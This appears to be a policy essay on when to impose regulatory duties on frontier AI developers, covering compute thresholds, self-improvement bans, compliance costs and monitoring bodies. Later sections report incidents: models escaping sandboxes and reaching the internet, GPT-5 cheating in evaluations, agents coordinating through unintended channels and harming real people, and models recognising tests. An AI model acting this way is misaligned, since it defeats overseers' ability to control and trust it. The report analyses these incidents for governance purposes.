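If a model's dangers become visible only when millions of people use it, a duty that keeps it off the market until there is more evidence also prevents regulators from learning about those dangers. If laboratory tests can reveal the dangers, regulators lose much less knowledge by delaying release. They may not know in advance which case applies. Releasing the model to a small group of users is a possible compromise, though it could miss harms that appear only at a large scale.

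A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), studies a different kind of learning, in which the danger is already accepted as real and researchers are learning how to reduce it. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay AI by no more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival country overtake. Nobody knows whether the regulator can keep both promises, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

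The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. With the permitted year of delay, development may last at most 30 months. The regulator can therefore enforce the danger limit without exceeding the permitted delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

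Gan also describes a plan that comes fairly close to this minimum. The developer first devotes all its computing power to safety and then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

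These percentages are only as reliable as the forecasters' judgements behind them, to which Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply. A regulator would also have to measure the monthly risk, which nobody knows how to do. The more reliable lesson is that a delay helps only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer. Models already in use remain dangerous during a pause, so a pause without safety research could increase the total risk.

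The paper on computing power also finds that safety research is worth more if it happens early, because the results protect every later model. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, committing a fixed share to safety research before anyone knew how well the research worked had only a small downside.

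That is relevant to the claim that early duties fail because nobody knows what to require. A duty to spend resources on safety research doesn't have to specify the right safeguard in advance. But regulators would need to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and some research does both. This overlap makes an early commitment riskier in Gan's model, because the regulator can no longer be sure what the rule will cost.

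## What early duties cost and how they can go wrong

In the two-period example, an early duty was worse than doing nothing if it removed only a tenth of the risk or cost twice as much as assumed. Opponents of early regulation think real duties would often have one of these faults. They argue that nobody knows what to require and compliance would be expensive, especially for small companies. They also expect duties to create new dangers by keeping AI from people who could use it for defence and letting rival countries get ahead.

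### Rules that miss their target

A law on dangerous models must define which models it covers, and most proposals have relied on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding identifies 10²⁶ operations as a dangerous level. Legislators chose it as a rough way to capture the next generation of large models.

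It soon looked like a poor choice. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether that computation counts and how to treat training runs that fail and restart. If an AI model invents a more efficient training method, its successor might be more capable and still fall below the threshold.

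Legislators could apply duties to any AI system with a dangerous trait, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, but scientists disagree about how to measure it. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to test for the trait, since finding it would trigger the duties.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

The problem of definition is worst for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

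*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines self-improvement as an AI system proposing, making, testing and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. AI companies are gradually moving towards this. Anthropic has disclosed that its models write more than 80% of the code it adopts and lead 26% of its AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as before. It attributed some 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". None of this meets the definition, because people are still involved, but it is hard to say how small their role would have to become before it did.

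Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve the software that trains models. The answer is just as unclear for an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but there is "no consensus on what that should look like".

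A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 shows how much a ban's scope depends on its wording. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The bill would instead ban any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

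The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake, since Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. But it proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations, and people facing that penalty need to know in advance what is illegal. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether a coding assistant "greatly" accelerates research. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would depend even more on the definition.

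### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

The developer's duties would then cover its procedures as a whole. For example, it might have to report regularly whether it had found dangerous new abilities in any model it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counted as a new one. The duties could also cover dangers that have little to do with a model's properties, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a foreign government that steals a training method.

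American law treats banks in a similar way. Bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, whereas a medicine usually stays as safe as it was when it was made. AI developers have more in common with banks than with drug makers because they keep changing the systems their customers use.

A developer might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts already know how to treat subsidiaries as one company, and with so few developers the trick would be obvious. A bigger problem is that companies with much smaller budgets may eventually be able to build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough in that case, but think it would still be necessary for the most advanced developers.

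The proposal is a good way to decide whom to regulate, but Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how safe a model must be. A law that only requires a company to follow its own safety plan won't improve a weak plan.

California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026, takes a similar approach to self-improvement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would cap the share of computing power these developers may devote to such research. It would also make them wait a set period after changing a model before using it to automate research.

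An inspector could check compliance with both rules without deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement, but a company would have an incentive to label its research as safety work, which the cap might not cover. Waiting may not reveal much either. Lorica doubts that months of public use would show how a model behaves with access to a developer's research tools, and thinks it more practical to require developers to test a model before using it to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 as urgent in *RTFB*, but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

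Legislators can limit the damage from a bad rule by adding a sunset clause, which makes the rule expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but it repeatedly extended surveillance powers from 2001 that were due to end in 2005. A sunset clause requires a vote to keep the rule, but it doesn't ensure that the vote depends on evidence. It would work better if the regulator also had to publish a review of the rule's results some months before the expiry date.

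### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for laws aimed at frontier developers are scarce, so people usually argue from other fields. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, collect several such figures, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives one for American banking:

| Rules | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| California's consumer privacy law | $55 billion in initial compliance |
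| Financial-crime rules in the US and Canada | $61 billion a year |
| US banking reforms of 2010 (the Dodd-Frank Act) | More than $50 billion a year |
| Quality rules for nuclear plants | A premium of 23% on concrete and 41% on steel |
| All regulation, for an average US firm | 1.34% of labour costs |

These totals are large partly because the laws cover so many companies. If a developer spent its whole $1 billion research budget on wages, the average firm's 1.34% would come to about $13 million a year. The total for ten such developers would be $134 million, far below the $2 billion duty in the earlier break-even example. Frontier developers would probably face heavier duties than an average firm, but testing and paperwork alone are unlikely to cost each of them $200 million a year.

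Delay could cost much more. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, each month of delay costs its developer more than $800 million in sales. Customers also lose whatever they would have gained from using it.

Cost estimates made before a law takes effect can be unreliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had applied their highest figure far too widely. Both sides were discussing high-risk uses such as hiring, because the proposal did not yet include rules for general-purpose models.

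There is better evidence that regulation can hurt small firms. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study finding that the EU's data protection law led about a third of apps on Google's app store to leave the market. According to Abiri, 90% of small American banks reported higher compliance costs after the 2010 reforms, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan.

Size thresholds are supposed to keep these duties from burdening small companies. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Training on that scale cost roughly $100 million in 2023, which most start-ups could not afford. But computing gets cheaper, so a threshold in operations gradually covers smaller companies unless legislators update it or add one in dollars. A company that has just crossed a threshold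 may also need the same compliance department as a rival with ten times its revenue, which could make it harder to challenge the largest developers.

Regulating how AI is used instead, as Wang and colleagues prefer, could cost more because far more companies use AI than train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs and services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

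### Leaving compliance to AI

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to make compliance cheaper. AI agents could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and answer regulators' questions. They could not guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait. Technology has cut the cost of meeting rules before. President Obama's limits on power-station emissions were cheaper to meet than officials had estimated, mainly because renewable energy became less expensive.

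O'Keefe and Frazier suggest "automatability triggers", which would delay some rules until AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law would fine anyone who, without permission, exported the weights of a model that made a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. It would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for at most $10,000 each. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

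Showing that a test is that accurate would be hard. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and have it detect all of them. Nobody has 300 such models, and building them would be reckless. Establishing that even one model is dangerous is hard, as the inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

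O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could also arise before the test is available. The law would then have no effect when people most needed it. Legislators could add a second trigger that brought the law into force on strong evidence of danger, regardless of the cost of compliance. A malicious developer could also misuse the test by rewarding a model in training whenever the test flagged it as dangerous.

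Another assumption is that regulators can trust the automated checks. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that proper use of an approved system could count as evidence that a company has complied. If a popular system had a flaw, several noncompliant developers might then appear compliant. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them, and automating the test doesn't remove that problem.

Automation therefore seems likely to make reporting and routine testing cheaper. It would do much less to reduce the losses from delay or from safeguards that make a model less useful.

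### Access for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction forecasts as a basis for policy. On separate grounds, they also oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people and institutions adapted slowly.

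They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. If the limits did work, everyone would depend on a few companies. Those companies would become more powerful, and a flaw in one of their models could affect every product built on it.

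Safeguards inside a model also cannot reliably distinguish an attack from ordinary work. A fraudulent email can read like marketing, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely on downstream defences such as email filters. A model that can find a software weakness for a hacker can also find it for the software's owner. If a rule denies the model to both and the hacker gets a similar one elsewhere, the owner is worse off.

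They want governments to build resilience instead, so that society can limit the damage from AI and recover. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is resilient whether or not the attacker used AI.

Some harms would leave too little time to recover. An engineered virus could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, and a severe loss of control over AI might be impossible to undo. Building resilience is also slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI gradually, but those institutions include the water companies and hospitals that need to defend themselves. A criminal group can adopt a new tool the day it is released.

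Limits on access could be temporary. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a proposal for an "adaptation buffer", a period in which developers must withhold the weights of their most advanced models so that defenders have time to prepare. A developer can also give approved organisations a less restricted model, as Anthropic does for biology. But then the company decides who counts as a defender, and a small hospital is less likely to apply than a large laboratory.

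Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that their view depends on how AI develops. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman and could kill everyone. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is relevant to that concern, though faster progress at one company doesn't show that the rest of the economy is adapting faster.

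### Falling behind other countries

Politicians and companies often argue that regulation would let a rival win the AI race. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Even a sensible rule could increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. If an American law slows American developers enough for China to build the most powerful AI first, American regulators will have little say over that AI's safety. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could therefore oppose the law.

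Abiri says the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three and describes a trap in which each country drops its rules for fear of the other, leaving both less safe.

Abiri has some evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. But these figures are nearly two years old, and scores on some other tests Abiri cites converge partly because the best models are close to full marks.

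A short lead can also be a reason to avoid delay. If a country is three months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by three months removes the whole lead. That matters little if the rival would have caught up anyway, but a great deal if AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, because the first developer to reach that point might pull away permanently. Abiri's figures are not enough to determine whether it would.

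The evidence that regulation need not slow developers is mixed. Median review times for new medicines in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced reforms that included fees from drug companies. This shows that a better-funded regulator can work faster, but companies might have released their medicines even sooner with no review at all. A British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%, though the firms that took part may have been unusually well prepared. Abiri presents one survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey is about digital assets.

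China has also required security assessments of some AI services before release since 2023, and Abiri reports that this delayed a Baidu chatbot by about six months. That undermines the claim that Chinese developers face no rules. But China's rules are largely about political content, and a government can be strict about that while paying little attention to catastrophic risks.

Abiri's strongest point is that rivals can obtain what a country's own developers build. Hackers stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and other countries can download any weights that a developer publishes. A duty to protect unpublished models and training methods from theft would probably slow rivals more than it slowed the companies that had to comply, so someone who wants to win the race has good reason to support it.

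### Which duties the objections apply to

The objections are much weaker against reporting duties than against bans:

| Objection | Reporting duties | Safety standards | Prior approval, caps and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what to require | Weak, because the law need not say what is safe | Strong if the law fixes a method, weaker if it sets a goal | Strong, especially if the law can't define what it bans |
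| Compliance costs too much | Moderate, and AI may reduce the cost | Moderate to strong, depending on the safeguards | Strong, because delay is expensive |
| Defenders lose access | Very weak | Strong only if safeguards block legitimate users | Strong |
| Rivals get ahead | Weak if the reports stay secure | Depends on the delay | Strong unless rivals accept similar limits |

Reporting duties still need careful drafting. Published incident reports could help attackers, and a regulator can learn little from reports that leave out the important parts. When METR studied Anthropic's progress, the company redacted the most useful evidence because it might have helped competitors. A law could reduce both problems by letting developers give sensitive details to the regulator in confidence.

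Some safety standards also avoid most of the objections. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access, and the company paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. Engineers already know a lot about how to isolate computers from the internet, and doing so doesn't keep finished products from defenders or customers. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals.

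## What research, horizon scanning and monitoring can detect

Anyone who would postpone the stricter duties is counting on somebody to notice the danger in time. Governments pay for several kinds of watching, and people often use the names for them interchangeably. They differ in what people look for and in who has to act on the result:

| Activity | What people look for | Who has to act on a result |
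|---|---|---|
| Research | How a danger would work, and whether it is possible | Nobody in particular |
| Horizon scanning | Early signs of risks that are not yet established | Officials who decide what to study next |
| Monitoring | Changes in a known risk | A regulator or company that compares them with a limit |
| Early warning | A particular danger that is approaching | A named body with a plan ready |

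Suppose people fear that a model could copy itself to outside servers. Scientists who build a test for this ability are doing research. An official who notices scattered complaints about AI agents that keep running after their owners delete them, and asks whether this could become a problem, is doing horizon scanning. An institute that runs the scientists' test on every new model is monitoring. If the institute also alerts cloud companies whenever a model is found able to copy itself, and the companies have agreed to cut that model off, it has an early-warning system. Of these activities, only alerting the companies protects people directly. Officials have no duty to read the scientists' research, even if it is excellent.

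### When monitoring can replace a duty

Monitoring can substitute for duties only if three conditions hold:

1. The people who monitor have access to the evidence.
2. A signal comes before the harm, early enough for someone to act on it.
3. Some body has the power to respond, and uses it.

Even if each of the three conditions is fairly likely to hold, it may be unlikely that all three do. If each has an independent 70% chance of holding, all three hold only 34% of the time. That is slightly too low in the two-period example, where monitoring first beat an immediate duty only if a true hypothesis led to a timely duty at least 35% of the time.

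The conditions also need different remedies, because legislators can give a regulator access and powers but cannot make a danger visible before it does harm.

### Asteroids

Astronomers come closest to meeting all three conditions. Any country with a telescope can look for asteroids without needing anyone's permission. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can usually calculate its path for about a century ahead. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It had done so by 2011, and none of those it has found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

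Early detection makes an asteroid much easier to deflect. A push that changes its speed by one centimetre per second moves it more than 3,000 kilometres over ten years, about half the Earth's radius, and the shape of its orbit can increase this distance. In 2022 NASA tested this method by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 33 minutes, and NASA's threshold for success was 73 seconds.

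In December 2024, a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might hit the Earth in December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, has a rule to notify governments when the chance of an impact by anything wider than ten metres passes 1%. It did so at the end of January 2025. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 0.01% within a week, as astronomers made more observations. With almost eight years left, it was sensible to respond to a 3% chance by continuing to observe the asteroid, and nobody had built a rocket or evacuated a city.

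Even this system has large gaps. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region, by the end of 2020. NASA missed the deadline and has found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. It had no dedicated space telescope and plans to launch one in 2027. In 2013 telescopes on the ground missed an asteroid about 20 metres wide because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

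### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency collected cases in which people noticed early signs of a hazard but did too little about them. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* examined 14 hazards in 2001, including benzene and antibiotics in animal feed, and another 20 in 2013.

In 1898, for example, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the remaining uses of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The 2001 volume cites an estimate that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in western Europe over the following 35 years. In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a rare cancer, was plausible but unproven. The volume also cites a Dutch calculation that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos that year instead of in 1993, it would have spared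 some 34,000 victims and saved about €19 billion.

Inspectors had access to the asbestos factories and early signs of harm appeared, but the response failed. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so by the time there were enough deaths to convince everyone, many more people had already breathed the dust. A useful warning had to come before exposure. With AI, the equivalent of exposure could be when a developer publishes a model's weights.

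Governments have sometimes acted on theory alone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The worldwide agreement to limit the gases came only in 1987, after the discovery.

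*Late lessons* can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, because the agency mostly chose cases in which they did. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to address this objection by checking 88 alleged false alarms. They found only four in which governments had regulated a harm that wasn't real. But their count leaves out mistaken fears that never led to regulation, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth.

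### The bodies that watch AI

Several official bodies and exercises now cover catastrophic risks from AI:

| Body or exercise | Mandate | Access to models | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models, study their risks and advise the government | Before release, if the developer agrees | The developer may fix the problem, and ministers may act |
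| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Develop standards and test models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Before release, by voluntary agreement | CAISI can't order anything, but other parts of the government may act |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science for governments | None, since the writers rely on published evidence | Nothing automatic, and the report recommends no policies |
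| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year | None | Governments discuss the summary at a UN meeting |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Assess global catastrophic risks, including those from new technology, over 30 years | None | Federal emergency planners must prepare a strategy to protect civilians |

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes its new direction as "innovation-first" and notes that it has no mandate to make companies report incidents. CAISI concentrates on risks that testers can demonstrate. This focus suits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control, where much of the argument is about future models.

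The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can't reveal anything that companies keep to themselves. They are useful because they give governments a common account of the evidence. The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and limited it to non-military AI. When the assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against. The UN panel's findings go to diplomats, whereas the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act can alert a regulator with powers over developers.

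The US risk assessment is the broadest and slowest of these exercises. Congress passed the act in December 2022 and called for the first report within a year. The research organisation RAND published it in October 2024, and it covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The next is due ten years after the first, an interval much better suited to slow-changing risks than to AI. The strategy required by the act is about feeding and protecting people after a disaster, and it places no duties on AI developers. The British government uses its National Risk Register to score sudden emergencies over the next two or five years, but treats AI as a long-term "chronic" risk instead.

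### Access that others can withdraw

The UK institute has the strongest record of testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software. But the UK institute has no legal power to obtain a model.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from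 UK's AI* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

Access returned after only 17 days, but a developer can release a model in less time. The episode also shows that a company's goodwill may not be enough. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

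Incident reports can make up for some lost access. Several US states require them, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Britain has no such duty. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in British policy, along with the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or halt a release.

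New powers would solve only part of the problem, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could keep a model off the British market until the institute had tested it, but it would have much more trouble securing access to a model that an American company used only internally.

Even evaluators with access may have to rely on the developer's word. When METR assessed the risk of catastrophic loss of control from OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such answers are useful evidence, but outsiders can't easily check them.

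Testing can be dangerous too. In August the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for a few days in late September, it could neither run its riskiest cyber tests nor count on receiving new American models.

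### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators with full access would still have to measure what a model can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the paper public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

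Tests become more expensive as the tasks get longer. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

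At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The same test would then need 320-hour tasks and cost more than $10 million. Each specialist would take eight working weeks to finish a single task, and by then the models would be halfway to their next doubling. A government could afford the test, since $10 million is 0.5% of the $2 billion duty in the break-even example. It might have more trouble finding the specialists, and spending more would not shorten the eight weeks each task takes.

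METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model does this, comparing it with people gives only a lower limit on its ability, but regulators need an upper limit to rule out a dangerous ability.

Evaluators also need to see what a model is doing while it works. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK institute that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If tests and oversight both weaken, regulators should be less reassured when neither finds a problem.

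### How much notice AI gives

Researchers cannot calculate when an AI catastrophe would happen, but for some risks they can estimate a lead time. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

So if the institute finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model when it is released, governments may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That could be enough time to repair the most exposed software and warn hospitals. It is far too little time to draft and pass a major law, so legislators would have to agree on the response beforehand. Testing before release would add some weeks if the institute had access.

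The best evidence that minor failures may precede a loss of control is a series of incidents in summer 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister's statement to Parliament, describes cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some agents tried to get people to do things for them, such as putting malicious code on the internet. All of this happened during testing or development, sometimes after operators had deliberately reduced safeguards.

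The incidents revealed these capabilities without causing mass deaths, which supports those who expect a gradual build-up. But Narayan adds that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. The operators' main failing was not taking known precautions, much as factory owners had not controlled asbestos dust. It is also unknown whether a model capable of a catastrophic escape would make a minor one first, since it might not if it could tell it was being observed.

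### What followed from the warnings

In a September statement, Narayan cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also promised to consider stronger cyber-security guidance.

The UK institute gave a broader warning on 29 November in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The two directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They called themselves "highly uncertain" but believed that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also told the committee that organisations had reported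 more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's response. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed four principles for an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The principles are that people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes. The announcement also mentions a further £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The government asks developers to be transparent and to work with the institute, but the announcement creates no new duties for them.

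The warning went from a technical institute to Parliament in a day, which is impressively quick, and a week is too soon to judge the result fairly. But nobody had decided beforehand what should happen after such a letter. When an asteroid's chance of impact passes 1%, rules already set out whom the warning network must notify and why. The institute's directors could only describe their concern and leave the prime minister to choose a response.

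### A warning system borrowed from banking

Mehta (2026) proposes a way to connect findings to action, modeled on Basel III, the international rules that bank supervisors agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, banks must fund a larger share of riskier lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. Supervisors can require more of this funding when credit is growing unusually fast across the economy. Such rules are called macro-prudential because they address dangers that build up across the whole financial system, as well as in single banks.

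Mehta would apply the idea to AI that developers use internally. The most capable models usually run there first, and few laws cover them. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of loss of control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports and pass each one to specialists with a plan ready, such as isolating the model from the network. The coordinator could also spot patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards.

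The second part of the system would measure how strictly a company must control each model. It starts with an estimate of the damage the model could do, called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the number of systems and users it can affect. *A* and *R* both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 would count for 5% of its computing power.

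Another number, cumulative red-team hours, is the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta weights each hour by the expert's independence and access. In the illustration, an hour with the model's full weights counts five times as much as an hour with only the customer interface. An alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model follows its rules under pressure. A model with a high damage estimate, little testing or a low robustness score would need stronger controls, such as outside audits or slower deployment. Controls would tighten for everyone when AI was advancing unusually fast, and a dangerous test result could tighten them immediately.

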